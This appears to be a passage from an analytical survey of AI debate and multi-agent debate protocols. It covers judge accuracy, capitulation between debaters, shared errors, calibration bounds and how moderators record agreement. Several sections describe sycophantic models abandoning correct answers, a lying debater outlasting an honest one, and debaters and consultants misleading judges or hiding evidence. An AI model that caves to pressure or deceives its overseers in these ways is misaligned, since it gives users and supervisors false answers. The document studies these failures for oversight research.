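| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Three small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) all became less accurate after debate when left with their own views. The worst, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

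These figures don't fully support the title's contrast between people and models. GPT-5.2 improved significantly when judging from its own view, and two other models did when judging from an instructed one. When they could use their own knowledge, most models also ended up much more accurate than the human judges. People differ from the models in how many answers they corrected compared with how many they changed from right to wrong. After a debate, 19 people moved from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4, using its own view, corrected 5 answers and spoiled 17.

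Much of that difference comes from their starting answers. Sonnet 4 began with 162 right and 28 wrong, and the people with 38 right and 54 wrong. Both gave up about one in ten of their right answers, but people corrected about 35% of their wrong ones and Sonnet 4 about 18%. If Sonnet 4 had started with the people's mix of right and wrong answers and changed answers at its own rates, it would have gained about 6 points instead of losing 6. People may be easier to correct, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because Sonnet 4's correction rate rests on only five answers.

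The researchers assigned views to the models to even out their starting points. But the prompt told each model both to answer from its assigned view and to revise that view for good reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models reconciled these two instructions. Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever view it was given, and its accuracy with a false view fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false view rose from 4% to 20%.

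### Persuasion without accuracy

Judges can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the 2026 experiment, the average confidence of people who talked to a consultant rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. An opponent seems to limit unwarranted confidence, although people who read a debate and then discussed it with other judges gained further confidence but not accuracy.

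The errors in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had more ordinary causes. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing her mind, so the debaters could not respond to the reasoning behind her verdict. In consultancy, 52% of the errors occurred because the consultant kept the relevant evidence from the judge. The researchers expect better debaters to reduce errors in debate, and better consultants to increase them in consultancy.

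The 2026 experiment with people is a reason not to rely on this. Its debaters were far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, yet its judges' final accuracy was 58%, compared with 84% in the earlier trial. The two trials differ in many ways, including the questions, the length of the debates and how much practice the judges had. The difference directly relevant to the theory is that judges in the earlier trial could trust the wording of quotations from the story, while those in the later one had only the debaters' word. Without quotations they can trust, laypeople may have little basis for telling which of two fluent arguments is false.

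Speaking order can also mislead a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates between four models with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings, over 290 debates each. The second speaker can answer everything the first says, but the first can't answer the second's last statement. The effect is much stronger than the small advantage Irving and colleagues saw in their digit game.

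Combining independent judgments can improve accuracy, but letting judges confer does not always help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, weighting each vote by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for people in the study. Discussion between judges did not make people more accurate, and it could make models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority gave up their view 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Correct minorities gave in somewhat more often than mistaken ones, though that difference could be due to chance. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models,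 however, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

### Debaters who argue against their own view

When the rules assign sides, one debater may have to argue for an answer it would not have given unprompted. Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether this makes the debater less persuasive. They asked each of four debater models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times and treated the most common reply as the model's own view. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model's answer changed, which left 145.

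All four models won more often when they defended their own side. The researchers then showed GPT-5-chat pairs of single arguments by the same model, one for that model's own view and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat generally preferred the argument against the model's own view. It rated these arguments clearer and more relevant, and they contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side. A judge who rewards polish could therefore favor the debater arguing against its own view, even though that debater tends to lose the full debate.

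Carro and colleagues take the win rates as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But their data suggest another explanation. In debates with simultaneous statements, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued it, so the judge probably had views of its own. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may lean the same way on many of these questions. A debater defending its own view would then often be defending the judge's view too, and would win for that reason.

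Even if the advantage is real, it helps the judge reach the right answer only when the models' own views are correct. Suppose both debaters, without assigned sides, would wrongly tell the tenant that clause 9 settles the matter. The debater assigned to argue "no" has the only argument that would save her from a mistake, but it is arguing against its own view, so the advantage would go to its opponent.

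Letting debaters choose their sides, as Irving and colleagues recommend, avoids this, but debaters may then argue for what they think the judge already believes. When the researchers described the judge to the models before a debate as a person likely to disagree with them, the models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer. Without a description of the judge, they rarely switched. In training, a debater that learns what its judge tends to believe could do the same, and the debate would then confirm the judge's prejudices.

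### Questions that people have not settled

Some questions have no single correct answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, each with two defensible answers. They range from moral dilemmas to whether parallel universes exist and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Each of five models answered the questions itself, judged two short answers that a copy of itself had written for opposite sides, and decided the outcome of a three-round debate between two of its copies.

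The models were fairly neutral when answering questions but much more likely to take a side when judging or debating, even though the researchers had explicitly offered a neutral answer or a tie. A model that would tell a user that a question is open may therefore declare a winner after two of its copies debate it.

The judges seem to have been responding to how well each side was argued. When the researchers replaced the full answers with a bare "yes" and "no", the judge gave both very low marks and hardly favoured either. With full answers, it paid attention to the quality of the reasoning and presentation. That is a reasonable way to mark essays, but if a protocol returns the side with the higher mark as the answer, the user is told that parallel universes exist because the essay arguing for them was better. Judges of debates also tended to keep their initial view whichever models argued,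 so the verdict may depend more on the judge than on the debate.

### The cost of a yes or no

The lease question isn't open in this sense, but a yes-or-no verdict on it leaves out the condition about rent. Suppose nine in ten tenants who ask have paid their rent. A judge who has to choose will sensibly choose "yes", and one tenant in ten will get bad advice. An experimenter who had marked "yes" as the correct answer would still score this judge at 100%. All the accuracy figures above come from questions that the researchers treated as having one right answer, so none of them measures what is lost when a verdict leaves out a condition.

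One reply is that the judge can report a probability instead. This doesn't help with the lease. A 90% probability of "yes" is a fair estimate for tenants in general, but it is no use to the tenant who is asking, because she knows whether she owes rent but doesn't know that the answer depends on it.

Probabilities are more useful when the judge is in doubt, because a protocol could return only the verdicts she is sure of. The human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were right in 61% of all their judgements after a debate, and in 75% of those in which they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Those confident judgements made up only 28% of the total, so the protocol would need another way to answer the rest. The judges were also overconfident, since judgements rated at 85 or more should be right at least 85% of the time. *Debate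 Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found the same overconfidence in judges who were otherwise fairly well calibrated.

A tie is the natural verdict on the question about live music, if a model judge can be made to give one. For the tenant, a tie would be misleading because it implies that the contract could be read either way.

The format that Elasky and colleagues used avoids part of the problem, because the proposer words the answer and the judge doesn't have to pick a side. If A proposes a plain "yes" and the critic quotes clause 31, the judge can mark the answer incorrect, which is the training signal one wants. But the tenant learns only that "yes" was wrong, and nobody tells her about the rent unless the protocol lets A try again.

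## How agreement between debaters becomes the answer

Debaters that are allowed to revise their answers can correct each other's mistakes without relying on a judge to notice them. The final answer is the one they agree on, so its reliability depends on why they change their answers.

### Answering alone, then reading the other answers

In the basic procedure, from Du and colleagues, copies of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. The prompts are short. The version in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) asks each debater to treat the other answers "as additional advice" and to explain its own in at most 100 words.

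Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), define the procedure formally. In round 0, each model sees only the question. In every later round, each model sees the question and all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and the models all reply at once. A separate function extracts the answer from each reply. The debate stops when the extracted answers match, or after the last permitted round.

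The prompt tells the models to update their answers, but not to find out why the answers differ. Du and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees agreement. However, they found the models "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to better final answers. Later researchers found the method's benefits less reliable. According to the review of this work in *POIROT* (2026), a single model with a strong prompt does as well as the best discussion protocols on most reasoning tasks.

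### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang and colleagues added a search for the point in dispute and called the result Disagreement Resolution. Two different models first answer a multiple-choice question independently. The researchers kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two was right, then ran up to five turns of the following procedure:

1. Each debater compares the two latest arguments and identifies the crux.
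2. It updates its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each of the two answers.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. The more probable it thinks an answer is, the more likely it is to choose it.
4. It writes a new argument for the answer it now holds.
5. If the two answers match, the exchange stops. Otherwise the next turn begins.

A judge then reads the result and returns the final answer.

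The idea of a crux comes from Double Crux, a technique for people who disagree, described in a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong. Each person looks for a claim that would change their answer to the main question if they changed their mind about it. A claim that does this for both of them is a double crux, and they argue about that. In the lease example, "does anything elsewhere in the contract limit clause 9?" is a double crux because either debater would have to give way if it were wrong on that point. Jiang and colleagues use the word more loosely, and their crux can be a point that wouldn't change anyone's answer.

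Their actual prompt is looser still and does not include the probabilities in step 2. Each debater lists every concrete conflict between the two arguments and, for each one, names the side with the stronger case or calls it a tie. The debater then gives an answer, a cleaned-up argument and a confidence of "low", "medium" or "high". The debater can pick any of the listed options, so two debaters who both began with wrong answers could in principle reach the right one, although the experiments excluded questions where both began wrong.

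Jiang and colleagues name four moves. A debater with the right answer can keep it (persistence) or give it up (overthinking). A debater with the wrong answer can adopt the right one (recovery) or keep its own (stubbornness). Both move at the same time, so each turn has four possible results:

| | Wrong debater adopts the right answer (recovery) | Wrong debater keeps its answer (stubbornness) |
|---|---|---|
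| **Right debater keeps its answer (persistence)** | Correct agreement | They still differ |
| **Right debater gives it up (overthinking)** | They swap answers and still differ | Mistaken agreement |

The debaters can therefore agree on the correct answer, agree on a wrong answer, or still disagree after the fifth turn. Jiang and colleagues call these outcomes truth-consensus, agreement trap and disagreement collapse.

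One of their transcripts shows three of the four moves, all but stubbornness. The question asks which of five intermediate results is correct when making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o first answered 6, based on 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7 and doesn't involve a 6. Claude Sonnet 4 first answered 3/7. In the first turn they swapped answers, and in the second they swapped back. In the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again and Claude kept it, so they agreed.

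The debate reached the right answer but nearly ended on the wrong one. If Claude had kept its wrong answer for one more turn, the debate would have ended in the second turn with both models on 6. GPT-4o reported high confidence in all three turns, even though its answer went from 3/7 to 6 and back to 3/7. Claude didn't make the decisive objection, that 3 × 7 + 3 uses only three of the numbers, until its last message. GPT-4o changed its answer in that same turn, so it can't have read the objection first.

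### The judge at the end

Disagreement Resolution isn't a pure moderator-based debate, because a judge returns the final answer. The judge sees both final arguments and a note on whether the debaters agree. If they do, the judge is prompted to confirm that their shared reasoning is sound, and it may override them.

In practice, the judge hardly ever rejected an answer the debaters had agreed on. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 607 of 619 debates ended in agreement, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of them. The accuracy figures imply that more than 200 of those answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as a verifier of the consensus, but a moderator who only recorded the agreed answer would have returned the same result in all but two of the 607 debates. The judge had to settle a disagreement only in the other twelve.

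Jiang and colleagues expect from their analysis that when agreement is likely, the accuracy of the whole protocol depends mainly on the debaters, because the judge's ability matters only when they disagree. This helps if the judge is weak and the debaters are good, but it also means that the judge offers little protection if the debaters talk each other into a mistake.

### Why agreement might indicate truth

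Agreement is good evidence if the debaters reach it separately. Suppose each gets 70% of four-option questions right, their errors are independent, and a debater who is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. Both are right 49% of the time, and both pick the same wrong option 3% of the time, so when they agree, their answer is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence, and they are right 70% of the time.

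This reasoning covers only the opening answers. Once the debaters have read each other's arguments, matching answers may mean that one of them found a good reason to change or gave in. Explaining why honest discussion should lead to agreement at all requires a different argument.

In the best-known result on agreement, Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then their current probabilities are equal. A prior is a person's probability before receiving any private information. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Two people who trust each other can make their probabilities common knowledge by telling each other what they are.

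To prove this, let Ann's probability be *q* and Ben's be *r*. Ann's information sorts all possible situations into groups. She can tell which group the real situation is in, but can't distinguish the situations within it. Ben's information sorts them into different groups. If both probabilities are common knowledge, there is a set of situations that they both know contains the real one, and that consists of complete groups of Ann's and also of complete groups of Ben's. Ann's probability is *q* in each of her groups within that set, so the event has probability *q* in the whole set. By the same reasoning, it has probability *r*. Since they have the same prior, the event can have only one probability in that set, so *q* equals *r*.

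Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Ann tosses it once, sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben tosses it once, sees tails and puts the chance at 1/3. When they hear each other's figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, Ben can't tell how much evidence is behind Ann's figure, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. They may then need several exchanges, but Aumann concludes that they will keep revising until their figures are equal.

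The shared figure can still be wrong. If the coin actually lands heads nine times in ten, Ann and Ben have agreed on 1/2 after reasoning perfectly from two tosses. The theorem also applies to two people with the same mistaken prior, who will agree on a mistaken conclusion.

Debaters may agree without pooling what they know. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private, and somebody asks them how likely it is that the two coins match. Each says 1/2, whichever way their own coin landed, and they learn nothing by repeating the figure. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer. This is a good reason for debaters to exchange reasons as well as answers, and for a protocol not to treat early agreement as proof that the debaters have shared their evidence.

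Language models meet some of the theorem's assumptions better than others. Two copies of one model have nearly the same prior, but they also share the same misconceptions, and they don't update their beliefs perfectly. They exchange an answer and a paragraph of argument rather than probabilities, so a debater who is 51% sure of "yes" counts as agreeing with one who is 99% sure. The theorem also requires honest reports, since Ann can't learn anything from Ben's figure if he may have made it up. Aumann remarks that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. Models, by contrast, seem to agree without much reason to.

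### A bound from calibration

Jiang and colleagues try to connect agreement to truth through calibration, the match between how confident a debater is and how often it is right. A debater's calibration score, β, is the average squared difference between its confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if its answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so a lower score is better. Their lemma is that a debater who picks the answer it considers more likely is wrong with probability at most 4β. With a score of 0.05, for example, it would be wrong at most 20% of the time.

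The reasoning is that an error made with at least 50% confidence adds at least 0.25 to the total before averaging, so a debater with a low average can't have made many such errors. This works if "confidence" means the debater's confidence in its own answer. But the paper defines confidence as the probability the debater gives to the *correct* answer, which makes the lemma false. If a debater is certain of a wrong answer every time, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0 and the outcome is also 0, so it gets a perfect score despite always being wrong.

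The corrected version applies here because the experiments measured each debater's confidence in its own answer. Jiang and colleagues converted "high", "medium" and "low" confidence into 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The four debater models then have average scores between 0.24 and 0.27 over all their moves, while a debater that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. At the models' scores, the lemma allows an error rate of about 97% for the best model. For the other three it allows over 100%, so it sets no limit on their errors.

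The scale is part of the problem. Even a debater that was always right and always said "high" would score 0.0625, and the lemma would allow it to be wrong 25% of the time. The paper's main theoretical claim, that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough, applies the same bound to both debaters. It guarantees correct agreement with a probability of at least 1 − 8β, which is negative for the models tested and at most 50% on this scale. Only the experiments, therefore, support the accuracy gains that Jiang and colleagues report.

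They also found that debaters were better calibrated on persistence and recovery, with scores of 0.07 to 0.14, than on overthinking and stubbornness, with scores of 0.41 to 0.55. They take this as a sign that well-calibrated debaters drive good results. But persistence and recovery are defined by the debater ending up right, and overthinking and stubbornness by the debater ending up wrong. A debater who always says "high" would score 0.0625 on the first two and 0.5625 on the others, which is close to what the models scored. The scores mostly reflect debaters being about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

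### Capitulation

When one debater has the right answer and the other has a wrong one, discussion helps if the debater who is wrong is more likely to switch. Let *r* be the probability that the debater with the wrong answer adopts the right one in a given turn, and *s* the probability that the debater with the right answer gives it up. If they decide independently, the turn ends in correct agreement with probability *r*(1 − *s*) and in mistaken agreement with probability *s*(1 − *r*). When *r* equals *s*, these probabilities are equal, and a debate that ends in agreement is no more likely to be right than a coin toss between the opening answers.

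The share of each move that Jiang and colleagues report for each model is enough to work out both rates:

| Debater | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in almost every turn, whether or not the answer was right. This pattern fits capitulation, because a debater responding to the quality of the arguments should give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Kimi K2 Thinking comes closest to doing that. If two debaters both behaved like Kimi, about 71% of the agreements they reached in any one turn would be correct. GPT-4o was paired with Claude, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi, so the rates partly reflect the opponent each model faced.

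Yao and colleagues measured this tendency directly. They define sycophancy in a debate as an agent's excessive agreement with another agent at the expense of its own task. They ran five-round debates on multiple-choice questions, using 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and the validation set of CommonsenseQA. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B or both. In one arrangement, the debaters discussed the question among themselves, following Du and colleagues. In the other, a judge picked one of their answers.

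Their main measure is the share of debates that start with a disagreement in which at least one debater is right, and then fail to end with all of them right. They call this the disagreement collapse rate. It includes mistaken agreement as well as debates where the debaters still differ at the end, so it is much broader than what Jiang and colleagues mean by the same phrase. The results without a judge were as follows, with the better model's accuracy on its own as the baseline:

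| Debaters | MMLU-Pro: alone → debate | Failed disagreements | CommonsenseQA: alone → debate | Failed disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% → 66.6% | 63% | 85.5% → 83.6% | 82% |
| Two Llama | 62.9% → 62.0% | 62% | 85.0% → 83.7% | 86% |
| Qwen and Llama | 66.5% → 65.8% | 55% | 85.5% → 81.0% | 80% |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% → 72.1% | 32% | 85.5% → 85.6% | 43% |
| Three Llama | 62.9% → 65.2% | 37% | 85.0% → 84.5% | 49% |
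| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% → 73.0% | 27% | 85.5% → 85.9% | 43% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 66.5% → 70.4% | 33% | 85.5% → 84.9% | 52% |

Without a judge, two debaters never did noticeably better than the better of the two models alone, and on CommonsenseQA fewer than one in five of their useful disagreements ended with both of them right. Three debaters did better on MMLU-Pro, though some of that gain may come from having three answers to vote on. Adding a judge to the two-debater setup reduced the failure rate to between 36% and 46%.

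To find out whether sycophancy was the cause, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each debater from 0, for independent reasoning, to 100, for purely echoing the others. Across the CommonsenseQA settings, these scores correlated strongly (*r* = 0.902) with how often a debater abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini was looking for debaters who changed their answers to match the others, and a debater who abandons a right answer has usually done that.

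Yao and colleagues' second test is better evidence of cause and effect because it changes the debaters' behaviour. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first even if it means disagreeing to a "peacemaker" that tries to please the other agents, and tested every combination. The worst results generally came from debaters who were all very agreeable, but the effect was modest. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 percentage points, for Qwen and Llama on MMLU-Pro. For two copies of Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the gap was less than two points.

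Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and stubborn debaters, because a wrong debater can adopt the right answer only if it is somewhat willing to yield. Their results don't always support this. When Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, accuracy was highest with two stubborn debaters ("troublemakers").

Other attempts to fix capitulation by prompting have had little success. Jiang and colleagues told one debater at a time either to seek agreement or to resist it on 126 difficult science questions, and the number of right answers stayed between 84 and 86. Du and colleagues got better answers by prompting debaters to be stubborn, but with earlier models. If the habit of agreeing comes from training on human feedback, as Yao and colleagues suspect, a sentence in the prompt may not remove it.

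### Errors that both debaters share

Debaters can also agree on a wrong answer without either giving in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two causes of false consensus. One is conformity, where agents move towards what the others seem to think. The other is using the same or similar models, which make the same errors even though the designers counted on independent opinions.

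Shared errors are a particular problem for a protocol that stops at agreement. If both debaters overlook clause 31 and open with "yes", the debate ends before either has given a reason. Jiang and colleagues' experiments can't measure how often this happens, because they excluded every question on which the two models agreed at the start.

Estornell and Liu also show how shared errors survive discussion. In their model, a debater interprets a question through some underlying idea of what it is about. Each answer it reads acts as evidence, shifting it towards the idea that would best explain that answer. Suppose a debater finds the mistaken reading of the lease slightly more plausible, at 60% to 40%, and an answer saying "clause 9 settles it" is twice as likely to come from someone with that reading. One such answer raises its confidence in the mistaken reading to 75%, two raise it to 86% and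 three to 92%. Answers from copies of the same model are not really separate evidence, because the copies all lean the same way for the same reason.

They prove that as the number of identical copies grows, the probability that a round of debate changes the most likely idea goes to zero. They also prove that the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as more of the debaters share a misconception. The first result concerns very large groups, so it can't be used to predict how often two debaters will go wrong, but the same mechanism can operate between two. One of their remedies is to show debaters only the most varied answers from the previous round, which makes little sense when there are only two answers. Another is to have a model look for misconceptions in each answer and try to refute them, which would still work with two debaters.

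Using two different models, as Jiang and colleagues did, should make shared errors less common. It can't eliminate them, because different developers train their models on much of the same text.

### Agreeing too early

Debaters who agree quickly may do so before the useful evidence comes out. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. By the third round, they had unanimously settled on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). Stopping as soon as everyone agreed saved time, but the accuracy of those early answers ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%. A user who knows only that the debaters agreed can't tell where in that range the accuracy falls.

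*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) tracked convergence round by round among four agents managing simulated investment portfolios. Before the debate, the agents proposed holding between 10% and 50% of their money in cash. After five rounds, they all wanted between 55% and 61%. Every agent ended up wanting more cash than any of them had first proposed, so the agreement was not a compromise. The biggest loss of variety came at the first revision, before the controls meant to slow convergence could take effect. Prompts against convergence made little difference. A portfolio has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show that the agents became less accurate, only that their proposals became more alike.

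More rounds don't seem to help. Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy was lowest in the first round and grew afterwards, and they recommend stopping after two or three. But debaters may need several exchanges to find the crux of their disagreement. Quick agreement isn't always a bad sign. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking often agreed within two turns and were right more often than GPT-4o and Claude, which took longer. The speed of agreement doesn't show whether the debater that changed its position had a reason to, which is what matters.

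Capitulation is also unlikely to be the only reason discussion makes models worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) distinguishes it from two other problems: the added context can disrupt a model's reasoning, and the mechanism that forms the consensus can fail. It finds that the importance of each varies by model. It also cites work by Wynn and colleagues in which debate reduced accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

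### If a debater is dishonest

All of this concerns debaters who are trying to find the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that their debaters generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They add that if a model is fundamentally dishonest, debate before a judge and Disagreement Resolution are "similarly vulnerable".

That is doubtful. Irving and colleagues designed debate for the case in which one side may be lying, and its opponent can keep exposing the lie to the judge until the end. In an agreement-seeking debate, a liar only has to outlast its opponent. If the liar never changes its answer, the debate can end only in agreement on the wrong answer or in no agreement. When Kimi K2 Thinking, the firmest of the four models, held the right answer, it gave it up 27% of the time. At that rate, over five turns against an opponent that never changed its answer, it would give in 79%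 of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, at 44%, would do so about 95% of the time. The judge would then receive a debate in which both sides agreed, and GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly every agreement it was given.

In an ordinary debate between an honest debater and a liar, the judge hears the honest case until the end, whereas an honest debater who capitulates starts arguing for the lie. A weak judge might still believe the liar in an ordinary debate, and two dishonest debaters working together would defeat either protocol.

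## What the moderator records, and what happens without agreement

A moderator does not decide which answer about the lease is right, but it still has to turn two debaters' arguments into one recorded answer. It finds each debater's current answer, decides whether the two mean the same thing, checks that the agreement is real, records the shared answer in a standard form and ends the debate. Any of these steps can change what the tenant is told, even if the debaters have reasoned well.

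### Finding each debater's answer

Debaters reply in prose, so the protocol needs a rule for picking the answer out of a reply. Estornell and Liu write this rule as a function *a*. If the reply *z* is "During the day, the sky is blue", then *a*(*z*) = "Blue". Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, define the same function under another name. If the two debaters' latest replies are *z*₁ and *z*₂, the debate ends in the first round in which

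*a*(*z*₁) = *a*(*z*₂)

or when the allowed rounds run out.

Estornell and Liu note that *a* can be a pattern search or a language model that reads the reply. A pattern search treats the same text the same way every time, but it finds only what its author planned for. Suppose the rule for the lease keeps only the first "yes" or "no" in each reply. A writes "Yes, if the rent is paid up" and B writes "Yes, clause 9 settles it". The rule drops A's condition and extracts "yes" from both replies, so the moderator records an agreement that the debaters haven't reached. If B instead writes "No, unless the rent is paid up", B means the same as A, but the rule drops both conditions and extracts "yes" and "no", so the debate goes on.

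### Deciding whether the answers match

Jiang and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions, so the protocol only has to check whether both debaters picked the same option.

Debaters who word their own answers can agree without using the same words. For example, one might say "she can leave if she isn't in arrears" and the other "yes, if the rent is paid up". A literal comparison would count these as a disagreement, and if the protocol then returns nothing, the tenant gets no answer.

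A language model can recognise paraphrases, but it has to decide how much difference to ignore. Treating "Paris" and "the city of Paris" as the same answer is harmless. But if the model treated "yes" and "yes, if the rent is paid up" as the same and recorded the shorter one, the tenant wouldn't learn about the condition.

A finer scale would help here. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a model rates how far a reply agrees with the other debater's contribution, on four levels from strong agreement to strong disagreement. It is instructed to ignore politeness, and it doesn't see how much agreement the debaters themselves report. A reply with small reservations about side issues can still count as strong agreement. If the reservations concern the claim's scope or exceptions to it, and they seriously limit the support, the reply only leans towards agreement. A debater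 who accepts clause 9 but insists on the exception in clause 31 would only lean towards agreement. A moderator that waited for strong agreement from both sides would keep the debate open until they had dealt with the exception. It would still need some understanding of the lease to tell a side issue from a serious exception.

### Checking that the agreement is real

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, give unusually explicit instructions for this check. They have two copies of a model discuss a dilemma with opposing priorities, such as keeping costs down and getting the best quality. After each turn, another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question and the two latest replies and decides whether the pair has agreed on a single plan that someone could act on. It should answer yes only if both explicitly consent to the same solution and neither is simply giving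 the other orders. It should answer no in any of these cases:

- They are still debating, brainstorming or asking questions, unless only details of an agreed solution remain.
- They have "agreed to disagree" or postponed the decision.
- One of them has given in unwillingly, with something like "fine, whatever".
- They have agreed on vague principles but on no specific action.

A and B would fail the last test if they concluded that the tenant should respect her contract, and the second if they concluded that a lawyer should decide. The exception for details is harder to apply. GPT-4o-mini could mistake the question of whether the tenant has paid her rent for a detail of an agreed "yes", and close the debate before anyone had settled that question.

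The test for unwilling surrender is a weak guard against capitulation. GPT-4o-mini would detect a grudging "fine, whatever", but it would probably accept "You're right, clause 9 is perfectly clear", because the two latest replies don't show that B has dropped an objection nobody answered. The test also suits negotiation better than questions of fact. In a negotiation, a grudging concession means that the plan doesn't serve both sides. In a debate about a lease, a debater may have a good reason to accept the right answer but do so grudgingly, or may cheerfully accept the wrong one.

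Another approach is to make debaters justify each change. The prompt in *HCP-MAD* (2026) allows a debater to change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its own reasoning. The debater has to write "keep" or "change" and name the error, and it is told to be extra cautious if it has held the same answer for at least two rounds. A moderator could then refuse to record any change that came without a reason. This would stop debaters from simply giving in, but B could name a real error, such as having assumed that every lease binds for a full year, and still overlook clause 31. The rule also gives a debater that is stubbornly wrong another reason to keep its answer.

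The moderator can also check the evidence that the debaters cite. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, measure overlap as the number of passages cited by both debaters divided by the number cited by at least one. They treat rising overlap together with shrinking disagreement as a sign that the debaters have really converged. At the start of the lease debate, A cites clause 9 and B cites clause 31, so the overlap is 0. If both end up citing both clauses, it is 1. It is also 1 if B gives in and both cite only clause 9. A moderator who doesn't understand leases can still tell these two cases apart by comparing the citations with those from earlier rounds, because in the second case clause 31 has disappeared without anyone answering it.

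Language models may be poor at spotting premature consensus. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, labelled the errors in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and 500 that ended in a right one. They found premature consensus in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. They then used 304 debates to test ways of predicting it one round before it began. A language model was right in 53% of the debates, which was worse than never giving a warning (56%). A simple statistical model that tracked only how the debaters' answers and confidence had changed was right in 66%. Forecasting an error is harder than recognising one afterwards, so the language model might do better as a moderator. Still, the result favours tracking these changes over asking a model to judge the transcript.

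### Writing the answer down and ending the debate

Many protocols file the result under a category so that a program can use it. Suppose the categories for the lease question are "yes", "no" and "unresolved", and the debaters agree on "yes, if the rent is paid up". Filing this under "yes" drops the condition, and filing it under "unresolved" hides their agreement. Adding a "conditional" category helps only if the moderator also keeps the wording, because the tenant can't learn the condition from the category alone.

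Closed lists make debates easier to score and questions easier to answer. Chang and Chang found that models identified diseases from symptoms with 95% to 97% accuracy when they chose among 30 labels, but with 73% to 78% accuracy when they could write any diagnosis. The list helped because it always included the right label, which nobody can guarantee for a new question.

It also matters who writes the final text. In *Learning to Negotiate*, one of the two debaters writes it after the discussion ends. A debater that had started with a plain "yes" might mention the rent only in passing or leave it out. It would take one more turn to show both debaters the text and ask each to confirm it.

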